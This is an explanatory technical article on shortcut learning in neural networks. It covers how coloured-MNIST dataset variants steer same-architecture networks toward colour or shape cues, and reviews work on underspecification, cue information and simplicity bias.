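# Shortcut learning induced by training-data design in networks of the same architecture

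## What a shortcut is and why one dataset allows several solutions

Shortcut learning occurs when a neural network solves a task using a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that classifies cows correctly when they stand on grass but fails when they are on a beach. Most research on shortcut learning tries to prevent it, but some researchers induce it deliberately. They alter the training data so that networks of the same design rely on different, known patterns, and then use those networks to test methods for explaining and comparing neural networks.

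A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. An input, such as the pixel values of an image, passes through a series of layers. Each layer combines the values it receives according to its own weights and passes the result to the next. The architecture is the network's fixed layout: the layers, their sizes and their connections. In supervised training, the network receives examples paired with the correct answers, called labels. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and an optimiser changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. The weights start at random values, and the examples usually arrive in random order. The seed determines both, so comparing two runs that differ only in seed shows how much of the outcome is due to chance.

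Researchers test whether a network has learned anything general by scoring it on a held-out test set, which contains examples kept out of training. They usually split one collection at random, so the test examples follow the same distribution as the training examples and contain the same regularities. This is a sensible way to check for memorisation but a poor way to check how the network gets its answers.

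### Coloured digits

MNIST is a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and Coloured MNIST is a family of altered versions of it. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) starts from a version in which each of the ten digit classes has its own background colour, with every 0 on red, every 1 on green, and so on. The shade varies at random by 10% from image to image so that a network cannot rely on exact pixel values.

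A network can classify such an image from the shape of the digit or from the colour. Both are cues, meaning patterns in the input that a network could use to predict the label, and here each is enough on its own. There may be other solutions that a person would not think of. Smith and colleagues mention that a network might rely on a few pixels that are never white, such as those in the corners, or on the amount of white that a digit adds.

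Geirhos and colleagues give a still simpler case, in which a network has to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, position and the number of white pixels each separate the two classes, the last because the moons are smaller. A plain three-layer network learned position. It did very well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to chance accuracy when the objects appeared elsewhere. Nothing in the training data favours shape over the other two solutions, although most people would call it the right answer.

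### Overfitting, leakage and useful context

Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by the data they work on. Some rules fit the training data but fail on held-out examples from the same distribution, which is overfitting. Others also work on the held-out examples but fail on data that differ systematically from the training data, and these rules are shortcuts. The intended solution works on all three. An ordinary held-out test can therefore expose overfitting but not a shortcut. We can also call a cue a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change.

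Label leakage overlaps with shortcuts but is a separate concept. A label leaks when the input contains a trace of somebody having already worked out the answer. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) discusses a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink would be absent in real use, where the network's output is supposed to inform the doctor's judgment. Leakage describes how a cue got into the data, and a leaked cue becomes a shortcut when it is missing from later data. Grass behind cows is not a leak, since cows do graze, but it can still be a shortcut. The background colours in coloured MNIST are strictly speaking a leak, because the experimenter picks them by looking at the label, but this leak is deliberate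 and known.

A cue that has little to do with the object can still be valid, depending on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of sorting photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. In nature, waterbirds appear more often in front of water. The background is a spurious cue if the aim is to classify by the bird's own features, but if the aim is to classify by habitat, the background is the relevant cue and the bird's features are spurious. The images and labels could be the same in both cases. The paper contrasts this with correlations that exist only because of how somebody collected the data, for instance if only the waterbird photographs carried a photographer's signature.

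Whether a solution is a shortcut depends on the conditions of later use as much as on the aim. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, partly by a metal token visible on the scan. Combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate gave reasonably good predictions, but it stopped helping on scans from new hospitals.

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky and colleagues (2019) measured this dependence on an older, two-class version of coloured MNIST. They put the digits 0–4 in one class and 5–9 in the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time. They coloured the images red or green so that colour matched the label 80% of the time in one part of the training data and 90% in another. A network trained in the ordinary way was 87.4% accurate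 under those conditions. When they reversed the link, so that colour matched the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy fell to 17.1%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. A network given greyscale images scored about 73% in both cases.

If the colours had kept their link to the label, colour would have remained the better cue, so the network's reliance on it was not in itself a mistake. Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce the problem to two bits. The digit bit $X_1$ is the label $Y$ ($+1$ or $-1$) flipped with probability $\alpha$, and the colour bit $X_2$ is $Y$ flipped with probability $\beta$. The digit is the more reliable cue only because $\alpha$ stays at 0.25 in every condition, while $\beta$ goes from 0.1 or 0.2 in training to 0.9 in the test. If $\beta$ stayed fixed and $\alpha$ changed instead, the digit's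 shape would be the shortcut.

### When the right cue costs accuracy and when it does not

Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists three approaches, which define a shortcut as a cue that fails when the data distribution shifts, a cue whose link to the label is not causal, or a cue that small adversarial changes to the input can break. The first is closest to the definition used by Geirhos and colleagues and to the one used here.

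Within that first approach, *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks during training, but carries no such extra information in deployment. By this definition, colour would not count as spurious in the ten-class coloured digits, because shape already determines the label and colour adds no information about it. Steinmann and colleagues handle this case better by defining the term by relevance to the task, and they hold that even a perfect correlation can be spurious.

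D'Amour and colleagues describe two modes of failure. In the structural mode, a network has to give up test accuracy to behave as desired. This happens with the two-class digits, where shape is right 75% of the time and colour 80 to 90%, so a network that relies on shape loses at least five percentage points. In the underspecified mode there is no such conflict. A network that reads shape in the ten-class version can score as well as one that reads colour, and the training data do not determine which of them training produces. The ten-class version is therefore suitable for deliberately constructing different networks, because all of them can be good at the task.

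### What selects the solution

When several solutions fit a dataset, the data alone do not determine which one a network learns. Geirhos and colleagues name four influences: architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation.

The architecture makes some rules easy to express and others hard. In the stars-and-moons task, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, could not have learned the position shortcut. The data determine which cues predict the label. Geirhos and colleagues note that more data of the same kind seldom removes a shortcut, whereas modifying the data to block a particular shortcut has worked in several cases. Once a network has learned a simple cue that suffices, the usual loss function for classification does little to make it learn others.

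The optimiser is the least obvious of the four, since one might expect it to affect only training speed. Li, Gai and Zhang found on two-class coloured MNIST that smaller batches, which make weight updates noisier because each uses fewer examples, reduced the reliance on colour. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that the optimiser affects which solution a network learns. In one of its examples, small networks started from identical weights and learned three scrambled versions of MNIST in turn, and the dimensionality of their internal activations ended up differing by optimiser. The experiment does not measure which cue a network uses, so it supports the general claim but provides little evidence about shortcuts.

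### Why test accuracy does not settle it

Even with all four influences fixed, the outcome can vary. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different networks with about equally good held-out performance. Their example is a textbook epidemic model with a transmission rate $\beta$ (unrelated to the flip rate above) and an infectious period $D$. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, so the case counts determine only that difference, and countless pairs of values fit them equally well. The peaks forecast from those pairs can differ in height by orders of magnitude.

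To show the same thing in deep learning, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the ImageNet photograph collection, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the ordinary test set was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Average accuracy on those versions was only about 20%, so the larger spread could just be noise on a hard test. They checked for this on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs showing familiar objects in unusual settings. The spread between networks there was significantly larger than random errors would produce (p = 0.002), while the spread on the ordinary test set was not (p = 0.203).

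Pixelation, though, tests robustness in general and does not identify a particular cue. Their experiments with the language model BERT come closer to doing so. They trained 100 networks that differed only in seed to rate how similar two sentences are. The networks performed similarly on the usual measure, with ratings that correlated with human ones at between 0.87 and 0.90. D'Amour and colleagues then tested whether each network rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. In some networks this preference followed the actual share of women in each profession fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.7, while in others the correlation was only 0.3. A network's score on the ordinary test was at best a weak guide to how much it relied on gender.

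The cleanest demonstration I know of in this literature uses brackets, because there the competing rules are exact.

 

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind language models, to accept or reject strings of brackets. One rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets. A stricter rule also requires proper nesting, so that no bracket closes before it opens. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, and every network reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind.

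The researchers then tried 1,000 strings with equal counts but bad nesting. Of the 270 networks, 66 accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90%, as the nesting rule would. Another 18 went by the first bracket alone, a rule that none of them could have been using on ordinary strings. Many of the rest fell in between. Part of this variation came from the settings, since 61 of the 66 networks that accepted every string had only one layer. But among networks with identical settings, changing only the initial weights or only the order of the examples could move the result by more than 90 percentage points. These are tiny networks on an artificial task, and such extreme swings may be rare elsewhere, but they show that the test score is not enough to infer which rule a network learned.

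### Choosing the solution through the data

Underspecification is a problem when deploying a network, but it is useful for making networks that differ in a known way, because several good solutions exist and the data can be used to pick one. In this design, the architecture, loss function, optimiser and training settings stay the same, and only the training data changes.

Smith and colleagues trained one network on images of coloured digits in which shape predicted the label and colour was random, and another on images in which colour predicted the label and shape was random. They kept the architecture the same so that they could compare the networks one to one. The target task was still to classify the original coloured digits, where both cues work. Each network scored over 98% on the target test set, the held-out images from that task, so this score alone doesn't distinguish them from a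 network trained on the original data.

Comparisons of this kind can also show which layers of a network contribute to a shortcut. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares networks trained on skewed and on clean data, layer by layer, and finds that the effect is spread throughout the network. Early layers contribute mostly by encoding the spurious cue, while later layers contribute mostly by losing the intended cue.

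Seeds still vary under this design, so training a single network per dataset is not enough. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) raises the same problem in medical imaging, where a significant difference between two models is weaker evidence than it appears if two runs of one model can also differ significantly. A gap between a colour network and a shape network can be attributed to the training data only if it is larger than the gap between two colour networks.

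Altering the data directly controls only whether a cue is useful for predicting the label. Smith and colleagues point out that a network trained to name the colour of images that also contain random digits may still represent the digits' shapes, even though these don't help it classify the images. To rule out this possibility, they trained another network on plain coloured squares with no digits.

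## Building dataset variants that favour one cue

An experimenter who wants a network to rely on one cue can change how that cue relates to the label, or whether it appears in the input at all. There are five basic operations:

1. Correlate the cue with the label, for example by giving every 0 a red background.
2. Randomise the cue, so that it still varies from image to image but does not predict the label.
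3. Remove the cue from the images.
4. Change which cue defines the label, so that the right answer for a 7 on a red background depends on the red instead of the 7.
5. Correlate the cue partly, so that it predicts the label most of the time.

All of these require changing one cue while leaving everything else alone, which is hard to do with photographs. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun and colleagues, 2019) discusses a collection in which most of the frogs sit in swamps. Showing a frog in a desert instead wouldn't change its label, but somebody would have to find or generate the photographs. A short program is enough for handwritten digits on a plain background. Bahng and colleagues released one that downloads MNIST and colours the backgrounds, with a single setting for how strongly colour is linked to digit. Smith and colleagues used it for their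 coloured digits.

### The variants of Smith and colleagues

An MNIST image is a grid of 28 × 28 pixels, with brightness values from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The program makes every pixel above 0 pure white and fills the rest with the background colour, so each resulting image contains exactly two colours. This removes the grey shading along the edges of pen strokes and makes the strokes slightly thicker.

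Smith and colleagues show the ten base colours as swatches and name only the red for 0 and the green for 1. The random 10% variation applies to the red, green and blue values of the base colour. The shade is uniform within each image, and the test images vary in the same way.

The Correlated variant is the original set of coloured digits, which is the target task. Smith and colleagues expected networks trained on it to rely mostly on colour.

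In the Digit variant, the label is the digit and the background is one of the same ten colours, chosen at random, so a network has to find the digit on any of them. A colour image has red, green and blue channels. White has high values in all three, so a white digit almost disappears from the red channel when the background is red, and a yellow background would hide it in two channels. This is presumably why Smith and colleagues say that a Digit network cannot depend on a single channel or a pair of them.

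The Colour variant combines digits and backgrounds at random, as Digit does, but the background colour determines the label. A 7 on a red background has the label 7 in Digit and 0 in Colour, because red goes with 0 in the Correlated variant. The pixels follow the same distribution in both datasets, so any systematic difference between a Digit network and a Colour network must come from the labels. Because both datasets use the same label numbers, a 0 on red has the label 0 under either rule, and both networks can be evaluated on the same test.

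The Colour-Only images are the plain coloured squares, with the usual 10% variation and the colour again as the label. Smith and colleagues also trained networks on ordinary greyscale MNIST images, expanded to three identical channels. These images keep their grey edges, which the binarised digits lack, so a greyscale network might use the texture of the edges. Comparing a greyscale network with a Digit network therefore varies both the presence of colour and the look of the strokes.

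### How much each cue reveals about the label

Mutual information measures how strongly a cue and the label are linked. Write $C$ for the cue and $Y$ for the label. The entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before one looks at the cue, and $H(Y \mid C)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The mutual information is the difference:

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

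With ten equally likely classes, the label's entropy is $H(Y) = \log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits. A perfect cue removes all of this uncertainty, so it carries 3.32 bits of information about the label, while a randomised cue carries 0.

For a partly correlated colour, suppose that the colour matches the label with probability $\rho$ and is otherwise equally likely to be any of the other nine. Someone who sees the colour then knows that the matching digit has probability $\rho$ and each other digit has probability $(1-\rho)/9$. This gives

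$$I(C;Y) = \log_2 10 + \rho \log_2 \rho + (1-\rho) \log_2 \frac{1-\rho}{9}$$

At $\rho = 0.9$ this is $3.322 - 0.137 - 0.649 \approx 2.54$ bits. The colour is right 90% of the time but carries only about 76% of the information of a perfect cue.

The formula gives 0 at $\rho = 0.1$, where the colour matches the digit only as often as chance, but about 0.15 bits at $\rho = 0$, where the colour never matches and so rules out one digit. An experimenter who randomises the colours has to use the matching colour as often as any other, because always choosing a wrong one would leave a faint cue in the data.

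The table below gives the values for each variant in bits. It treats colour as ten categories and shape as the ten digit classes. The entropy columns show how much each cue varies, whether or not it predicts anything. The last row is a hypothetical version of Correlated in which the colour matches 90% of the time.

| Variant | The label is | Entropy of colour | Colour–label information | Entropy of shape | Shape–label information |
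|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | the digit, which the colour always matches | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| Digit | the digit | 3.32 | 0 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| Colour | the colour | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 0 |
| Colour-Only | the colour | 3.32 | 3.32 | 0 (no digit) | 0 |
| Greyscale MNIST | the digit | 0 (no colour) | 0 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| Correlated at 90% | the digit | 3.32 | 2.54 | 3.32 | 3.32 |

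The two cues in the Correlated row carry the same 3.32 bits, so a network that has extracted one gains no information from the other, and the total is 3.32 bits rather than 6.64.

These figures are slightly idealised. MNIST's classes are not exactly equal in size. *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019) gives counts from 6,313 to 7,877 images per digit, which lowers the entropy of the label by only about 0.002 bits. Randomising the colours of 60,000 training images also leaves a small accidental correlation, worth about 0.001 bits on average. Neither effect would change the table at two decimal places. Some digits are also hard to read, so shape is not quite a perfect cue.

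### Correlating a cue partly

Partial correlation can produce a graded series of networks, from ones that depend heavily on a cue to ones that hardly use it. The usual method is to include exceptions in the training data. Bahng and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional network at four values of $\rho$ and tested it on digits with randomly assigned background colours, so only the digit was informative. The next table lists the accuracy at each value, averaged over three runs, along with the expected number of exceptions in 60,000 training images and the information from the formula above.

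| $\rho$ | Exceptions in training | Colour–label information (bits) | Accuracy with random colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 60 | 3.31 | 10.4% |
| 0.997 | 180 | 3.28 | 33.4% |
| 0.995 | 300 | 3.26 | 72.1% |
| 0.99 | 600 | 3.21 | 89.1% |

From the top row to the bottom, the mutual information falls by only 3%, but accuracy rises from chance to almost 90%. When the test colours followed the same pattern as in training, the network scored 100% at all four settings. The dataset's mutual information is a poor guide here to how far the network relies on colour. The number of exceptions changes much more, from about six per digit to about 60.

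Papers define these percentages differently. *CosFairNet* (2024) uses 55,000 coloured digits with nominal exception rates of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5%, and lists 249, 491, 986 and 2,449 images whose colour conflicts with their class. Each count is about nine tenths of what the nominal rate implies (0.5% of 55,000 is 275). The program probably recolours the nominal share of images at random from all ten colours, so about a tenth of them get their own class's colour. Under that convention, randomising 10% of the colours leaves the colour right 91% of the time instead of 90%, and the colour carries 2.60 bits of information about the class instead of 2.54.

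Another way to weaken the cue is to add noise to it. In *Learning Not to Learn* (2018), each digit has a mean colour, and each training image gets a colour drawn from a normal distribution around that mean. The variance ranges from 0.02 to 0.05 across the versions of the dataset. *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations* (2020) uses the same approach and explains that colour identifies the digit perfectly when the variance is zero, but becomes less reliable as the variance grows because the colours of different digits start to overlap.

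Variation within a class therefore does little harm until classes overlap. The 10% shift that Smith and colleagues use seems well within this limit. Their Colour networks scored 100% on the target test set, which would be impossible if different classes often shared a shade.

An exception, such as a 0 on a plainly green background, contradicts the colour rule. Blurring only makes some examples ambiguous, such as a 0 whose colour falls between two classes.

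A dataset variant can also use a coarser cue. *Information-Theoretic Bias Assessment Of Learned Representations Of Pretrained Face Recognition* (2021) includes a version of coloured MNIST with two colours, each shared by a group of digits. If each group has five digits, colour carries 1 bit of information about the digit. It narrows ten classes down to five, so a network must also use shape to classify accurately.

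Experimenters can also create a partial correlation in photographs by adding an artificial cue. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, put coloured borders around the images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The border matched the class with probability $\rho$. On photographs without borders, accuracy was 78.2% for $\rho = 0.5$, 74.8% for 0.8, 58.5% for 0.95 and 10.2% for 1.0.

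The effect of a given $\rho$ varies between experiments. With one exception in 20, these networks still scored about 20 percentage points lower than at $\rho = 0.5$, whereas Bahng and colleagues' network reached 89.1% on digits with only one in 100. Some of the difference may arise because the content of a photograph is harder to learn than the shape of a digit, but the networks and tests also differed. Anyone who wants a series of networks that rely on a cue to different degrees has to find the right settings by experiment.

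### Randomised and absent cues

The mutual information between shape and the label is 0 bits in both Colour and Colour-Only. In Colour, shape varies as much as in ordinary MNIST but is independent of the label. Colour-Only has no shape, so the entropy of shape is 0, which limits its mutual information with the label to 0. The two datasets still affect a network differently.

Suppose that, partway through training, a Colour network's output depends somewhat on which digit is in the image. Because the digits are random, this dependence makes some answers wrong or less certain, which raises the loss. The optimiser then adjusts the weights to reduce the dependence. The network learns to ignore the digits because they are present in the training images and interfere with its answers.

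A Colour-Only network gets no such correction. Its training images contain no white strokes, so the loss is unaffected by how the network would respond to them. That response will vary with the weights training happens to produce. The strokes might have no effect on the network's predictions, or they might disrupt them badly.

The Colour-Only networks of Smith and colleagues classified 68.6% of the target test set correctly, while the Colour networks classified 100% correctly, although both had learned to identify the same ten colours. Smith and colleagues point out that a Colour-Only network may learn to rely on the colour being constant across the image, which it isn't when the image contains a white digit.

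Bahng and colleagues distinguish two ways in which test data can differ from training data. In the cross-bias case, a cue is as common as in the training data, but its relationship to the label has changed. In the cross-domain case, the distribution of the cue has changed, as when all the training photographs show wilderness and all the test photographs show indoor scenes.

Testing a Colour network on the target test set resembles the cross-bias case. The network's training data cover all 100 combinations of digit and colour, while the target test set contains only the ten matching combinations, which made up about a tenth of the training images. A Colour-Only network's training images contained no digits at all.

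The same contrast exists for colour. A Digit network has trained on ten backgrounds and learned to disregard them, while a greyscale network has never trained on an image whose three channels differ. Smith and colleagues note that its weights may come to depend on the channels being equal. That dependence could cause errors on coloured images even if the network recognises shapes very well.

An experimenter can exclude a cue by removing it or by randomising it. Removing it gives a stronger guarantee that the network has not learned the cue, since a network cannot learn digit shapes from images that contain no digits. Randomising it produces a network that works when the cue is present, which matters if the target task includes the cue. The guarantee is weaker, though, because a simple classifier may still be able to read the cue from the network's internal activations.

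Removing a cue only at test time raises a similar problem. Every training image in Truong and Truong's experiment had a border, so a test photograph without one lacked the cue and was also unlike any image used in training. The score of 78.2% at $\rho = 0.5$ suggests that this mismatch alone does not lower the score much, at least for a network that has learned to use the photograph itself. At $\rho = 1.0$, the score falls all the way to chance, which makes reliance on the border the obvious explanation.

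### Cues that survive

The operations above apply to cues the experimenter has thought of. Other regularities may remain in the images, and a network can use those too.

The corners of the image are Smith and colleagues' clearest example. Handwritten digits sit near the middle of an MNIST image, and *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* reports that 65 of the 784 pixels are 0 in every image. In the coloured variants, those pixels always show the background colour. A Colour network could classify every image correctly from a single corner pixel. Another might average the colour over the whole image and learn to correct for the white digit.

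The dataset has made both of these networks rely on colour, as intended. But they would give different answers on an image with a white patch in the corner, or one with two background colours. Colour networks may therefore work in different ways, even though they all rely on the same cue. Neither the label nor the test score distinguishes these two.

Colouring the strokes instead of the background, as *Learning Not to Learn* and *CosFairNet* do, would remove this leftover. The network would then have to locate the digit before it could use the colour. But with coloured strokes there is no simple equivalent of Colour-Only, because removing the digit would also remove the colour.

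In the Digit variant, the number of white pixels still gives some information about the digit even if its shape is ignored, because a 1 usually takes less ink than a 2. Michael Nielsen's online textbook, Neural Networks and Deep Learning, reports a test of a similar cue on ordinary greyscale MNIST. The method computes the average darkness of each digit in the training set and assigns a new image to the digit with the closest average. It classified 22.25% of the 10,000 test images correctly, against about 10% for random guessing. The figure for binarised digits may be somewhat different.

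A network that gets about 98% of the digits right cannot be relying only on a weak cue such as the amount of white, though such cues may still contribute. Nielsen adds that other simple ideas reach between 20 and 50% accuracy, so several weak cues might together account for a fair part of a network's performance. High accuracy does not rule out reliance on a leftover cue such as the corner pixel in the Colour variant, because that pixel alone is enough for a perfect score.

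A network may depend on regularities that carry no information about the label. Every image in the Digit variant contains exactly two pixel values. This does not help distinguish a 3 from an 8, but a network could treat every pixel that differs from the background as part of the digit, and then fail on an image with shading. Smith and colleagues similarly point out that images in the Colour variant always contain some white, so a Colour network may need white pixels to work properly and may fail on white patterns that do not look like digits.

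An experimenter can block the leftover cues one at a time. The 10% colour variation already does this for exact pixel values. Moving the digits around the frame would sometimes put strokes in the corners, and varying stroke thickness would make the amount of white less informative. But there is no general way to know when all the leftover cues have been found, and each change can introduce a new regularity. For example, moving a digit partly out of the frame cuts off some of its strokes.

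### Why the data constrain a network without dictating its solution

The images and labels determine which rules can achieve a low loss. A rule that depends on colour does worse than one that ignores it if colour is random. If colour is the only feature of the image that predicts the label, any accurate network must use it, so an accurate Colour network cannot be classifying by the shape of the digit, regardless of the seed.

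Many different sets of weights can still implement an accurate colour rule, and they can differ in which pixels they use, what else they represent and how they respond to images unlike any in training. The guarantee holds only if the network has learned the task. A poorly trained Colour network might respond haphazardly to the digits, despite the zero in the table.

The Correlated variant constrains the network least, since either cue is enough on its own. Smith and colleagues nevertheless expected networks to rely more on colour. If they do, mutual information cannot explain why, because both cues carry the same 3.32 bits about the label.

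## Which cue a network learns when several would work

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in a dataset, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In the Correlated variant of the coloured digits, colour and shape are equally predictive, but colour is probably far more available, because every background pixel carries it, whereas recognising a digit requires combining pixels from different parts of the image.

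### Equally predictive cues

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated 100,000 images of single objects, each with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. From these they drew training sets of 4,900 images in which two cues always went together (for example, every triangle might be red) while the third varied independently. They trained two convolutional image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on labels that either paired cue predicted perfectly.

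They then froze the weights and trained a linear classifier to identify each cue from the activations in the upper layers. A cue is decodable if its classifier succeeds. When colour and shape both predicted the label, colour was almost perfectly decodable from AlexNet and shape much less so. When shape and texture both predicted it, shape was more decodable. The order was the same in ResNet-50. In some layers of AlexNet, the less decodable cue was harder to decode than before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

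Networks with random weights already showed this order of colour, shape and texture. Hermann and Lampinen suggest that examining an untrained network could predict, with little compute, which cue it will use. However, decodability is only indirect evidence of use, because a linear classifier may pick up information that does not affect the network's output.

Hermann and Lampinen also measured reliance directly, using strings of 32 bits instead of images. Half of each string carried an easy cue, which a single linear layer can extract. The other half carried a hard cue based on the exclusive-or operation, so no single bit of it was informative. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time in every dataset, while the easy cue's rate ranged from 50% to 100%. To measure reliance on one cue, they tested the network on data in which the other was uninformative. When the easy cue matched the label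 80% of the time, the network relied on it more than on the hard cue. The network could learn the hard cue from the same number of examples, since it relied on that cue when the easy one predicted the label poorly.

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained deep neural networks (DNNs) on dSprites, a collection of simple drawn objects, to which they added colour. Shape, size, orientation and colour each had three values, and in the training set all four always changed together. For example, every object with label 1 might be a small red square at one angle, and every object with label 2 a large blue ellipse at another. Any one of the four cues was therefore enough for perfect accuracy.

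They tested the networks on all combinations of values, which makes this a cue-conflict test: the cues in one image can point to different labels. If a network gives a large red ellipse the label 1, it is following the colour. With $m$ cues of $L$ values each, the score for cue $k$ is the share of all combinations on which the network's answer $f(X)$ equals the value $i_k$ of that cue:

$$\text{acc}_k(f) = \frac{1}{L^m} \sum_{i_1,\dots,i_m} \Pr\left[f(X_{i_1,\dots,i_m}) = i_k\right]$$

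A network that follows one cue perfectly scores 100% on it and $1/L$, here 33.3%, on each of the others. The networks scored close to 100% on colour, and the result varied little over ten runs with different initial weights. It held for three quite different architectures, though one also made some use of the other cues. When Scimeca and colleagues left colour out, the networks followed size instead.

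When the experiment was repeated on photographs of faces, networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of these cues fully accounted for the networks' accuracy on images like those in training, so the networks were probably also using an unlabelled cue.

The same preference for colour over shape appeared in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent acts in an environment and training strengthens actions that lead to reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They then put it in mazes with a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, and it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way.

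### Simplicity bias

Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple functions when more complex ones fit the data equally well. Formally, the complexity of a function $f$ is its Kolmogorov complexity $K(f)$, the length of the shortest program that computes it. Earlier theoretical work suggests that a network with random weights computes $f$ with a probability of at most about

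$$p(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $a > 0$ and $b$ are constants that do not depend on $f$. Simple functions then occupy much more of the space of possible weights than complex ones do, so training is more likely to end at one of them.

Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed exactly, so the researchers instead looked for the narrowest version of the convolutional network ResNet-20 that could fit each cue's labels with less than 1% training error. This took about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape. For orientation, even 273,000 were too few. In the main experiment, ResNet-20 preferred the cues in the same order.

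They also looked for signs that colour solutions are more abundant. They took networks that each relied on one cue, moved their weights a random distance, and retrained them on the tied cues. Networks that had relied on colour still relied on it after large moves, while those that had relied on shape, size or orientation gradually shifted to colour. By this measure, however, shape ranked ahead of size.

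Two orderings of four cues would match exactly by chance one time in 24, so the match is modest evidence. The complexity estimate is also close to a direct measure of availability, since it reflects how large a network of the same type must be to extract the cue. The estimate shows that the cues differ in difficulty, but the main evidence that abundance in weight space causes the preference is the experiment with perturbed weights.

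### When availability outweighs predictivity

Tied cues reveal a preference but not how strong it is. Hermann and colleagues built synthetic data in which they could set predictivity and availability separately. Each example starts with a label $y$, which is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability. Two numbers then depend on the label: a shortcut cue $z_s$ and a core cue $z_c$, which is the one the network is supposed to use. They follow a normal distribution:

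$$\begin{bmatrix} z_s \\ z_c \end{bmatrix} \Big|\; y \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\begin{bmatrix} y\mu_s \\ y\mu_c \end{bmatrix}, \begin{bmatrix} 1 & \sigma_{sc} \\ \sigma_{sc} & 1 \end{bmatrix}\right)$$

The predictivity of cue $i$ is the probability that its sign matches the label:

$$\rho_i = \Pr\left(y = \text{sign}(z_i)\right)$$

The further $\mu_i$ is from zero, the less the two classes overlap. A predictivity of 0.9 requires $\mu_i \approx 1.28$, and 0.85 requires about 1.04.

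To turn the two numbers into an input for a network, the researchers gave each cue a random direction $w_i$ in a space of 100 dimensions and added the results:

$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c$$

The factor $\alpha_i$ amplifies cue $i$, and the ratio $\alpha_s/\alpha_c$ sets the cues' relative availability. Amplifying a cue leaves its predictivity unchanged, because a classifier could undo the scaling by dividing by $\alpha_i$. Separate experiments made a cue less available by passing it through layers of a random nonlinear network before adding it to the input. Networks again relied more on the cue that was easier to recover.

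Some reliance on the shortcut is justified, since it does carry information. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9 and the covariance $\sigma_{sc} = 0.6$ that Hermann and colleagues used, the best possible classifier gives $z_c$ about two and a half times as much weight as $z_s$, whatever the amplification. They therefore compared each network with this optimum, on a grid of $n = 900$ probe points covering combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$. With predictions $\hat{y}_j$ written as $-1$ or $+1$, reliance on the shortcut is

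$$\text{reliance} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\left|\sum_j \hat{y}_j\, \text{sign}(z_{s,j})\right| - \left|\sum_j \hat{y}_j\, \text{sign}(z_{c,j})\right|\right)$$

A network's reliance is $+1$ if it uses only the shortcut and $-1$ if it uses only the core cue. Its shortcut bias is its reliance minus that of the optimal classifier.

The standard network had eight layers, and the results are averages over ten runs. When both cues had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. At a ratio of 64 and a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, deeper networks had a stronger bias toward the shortcut.

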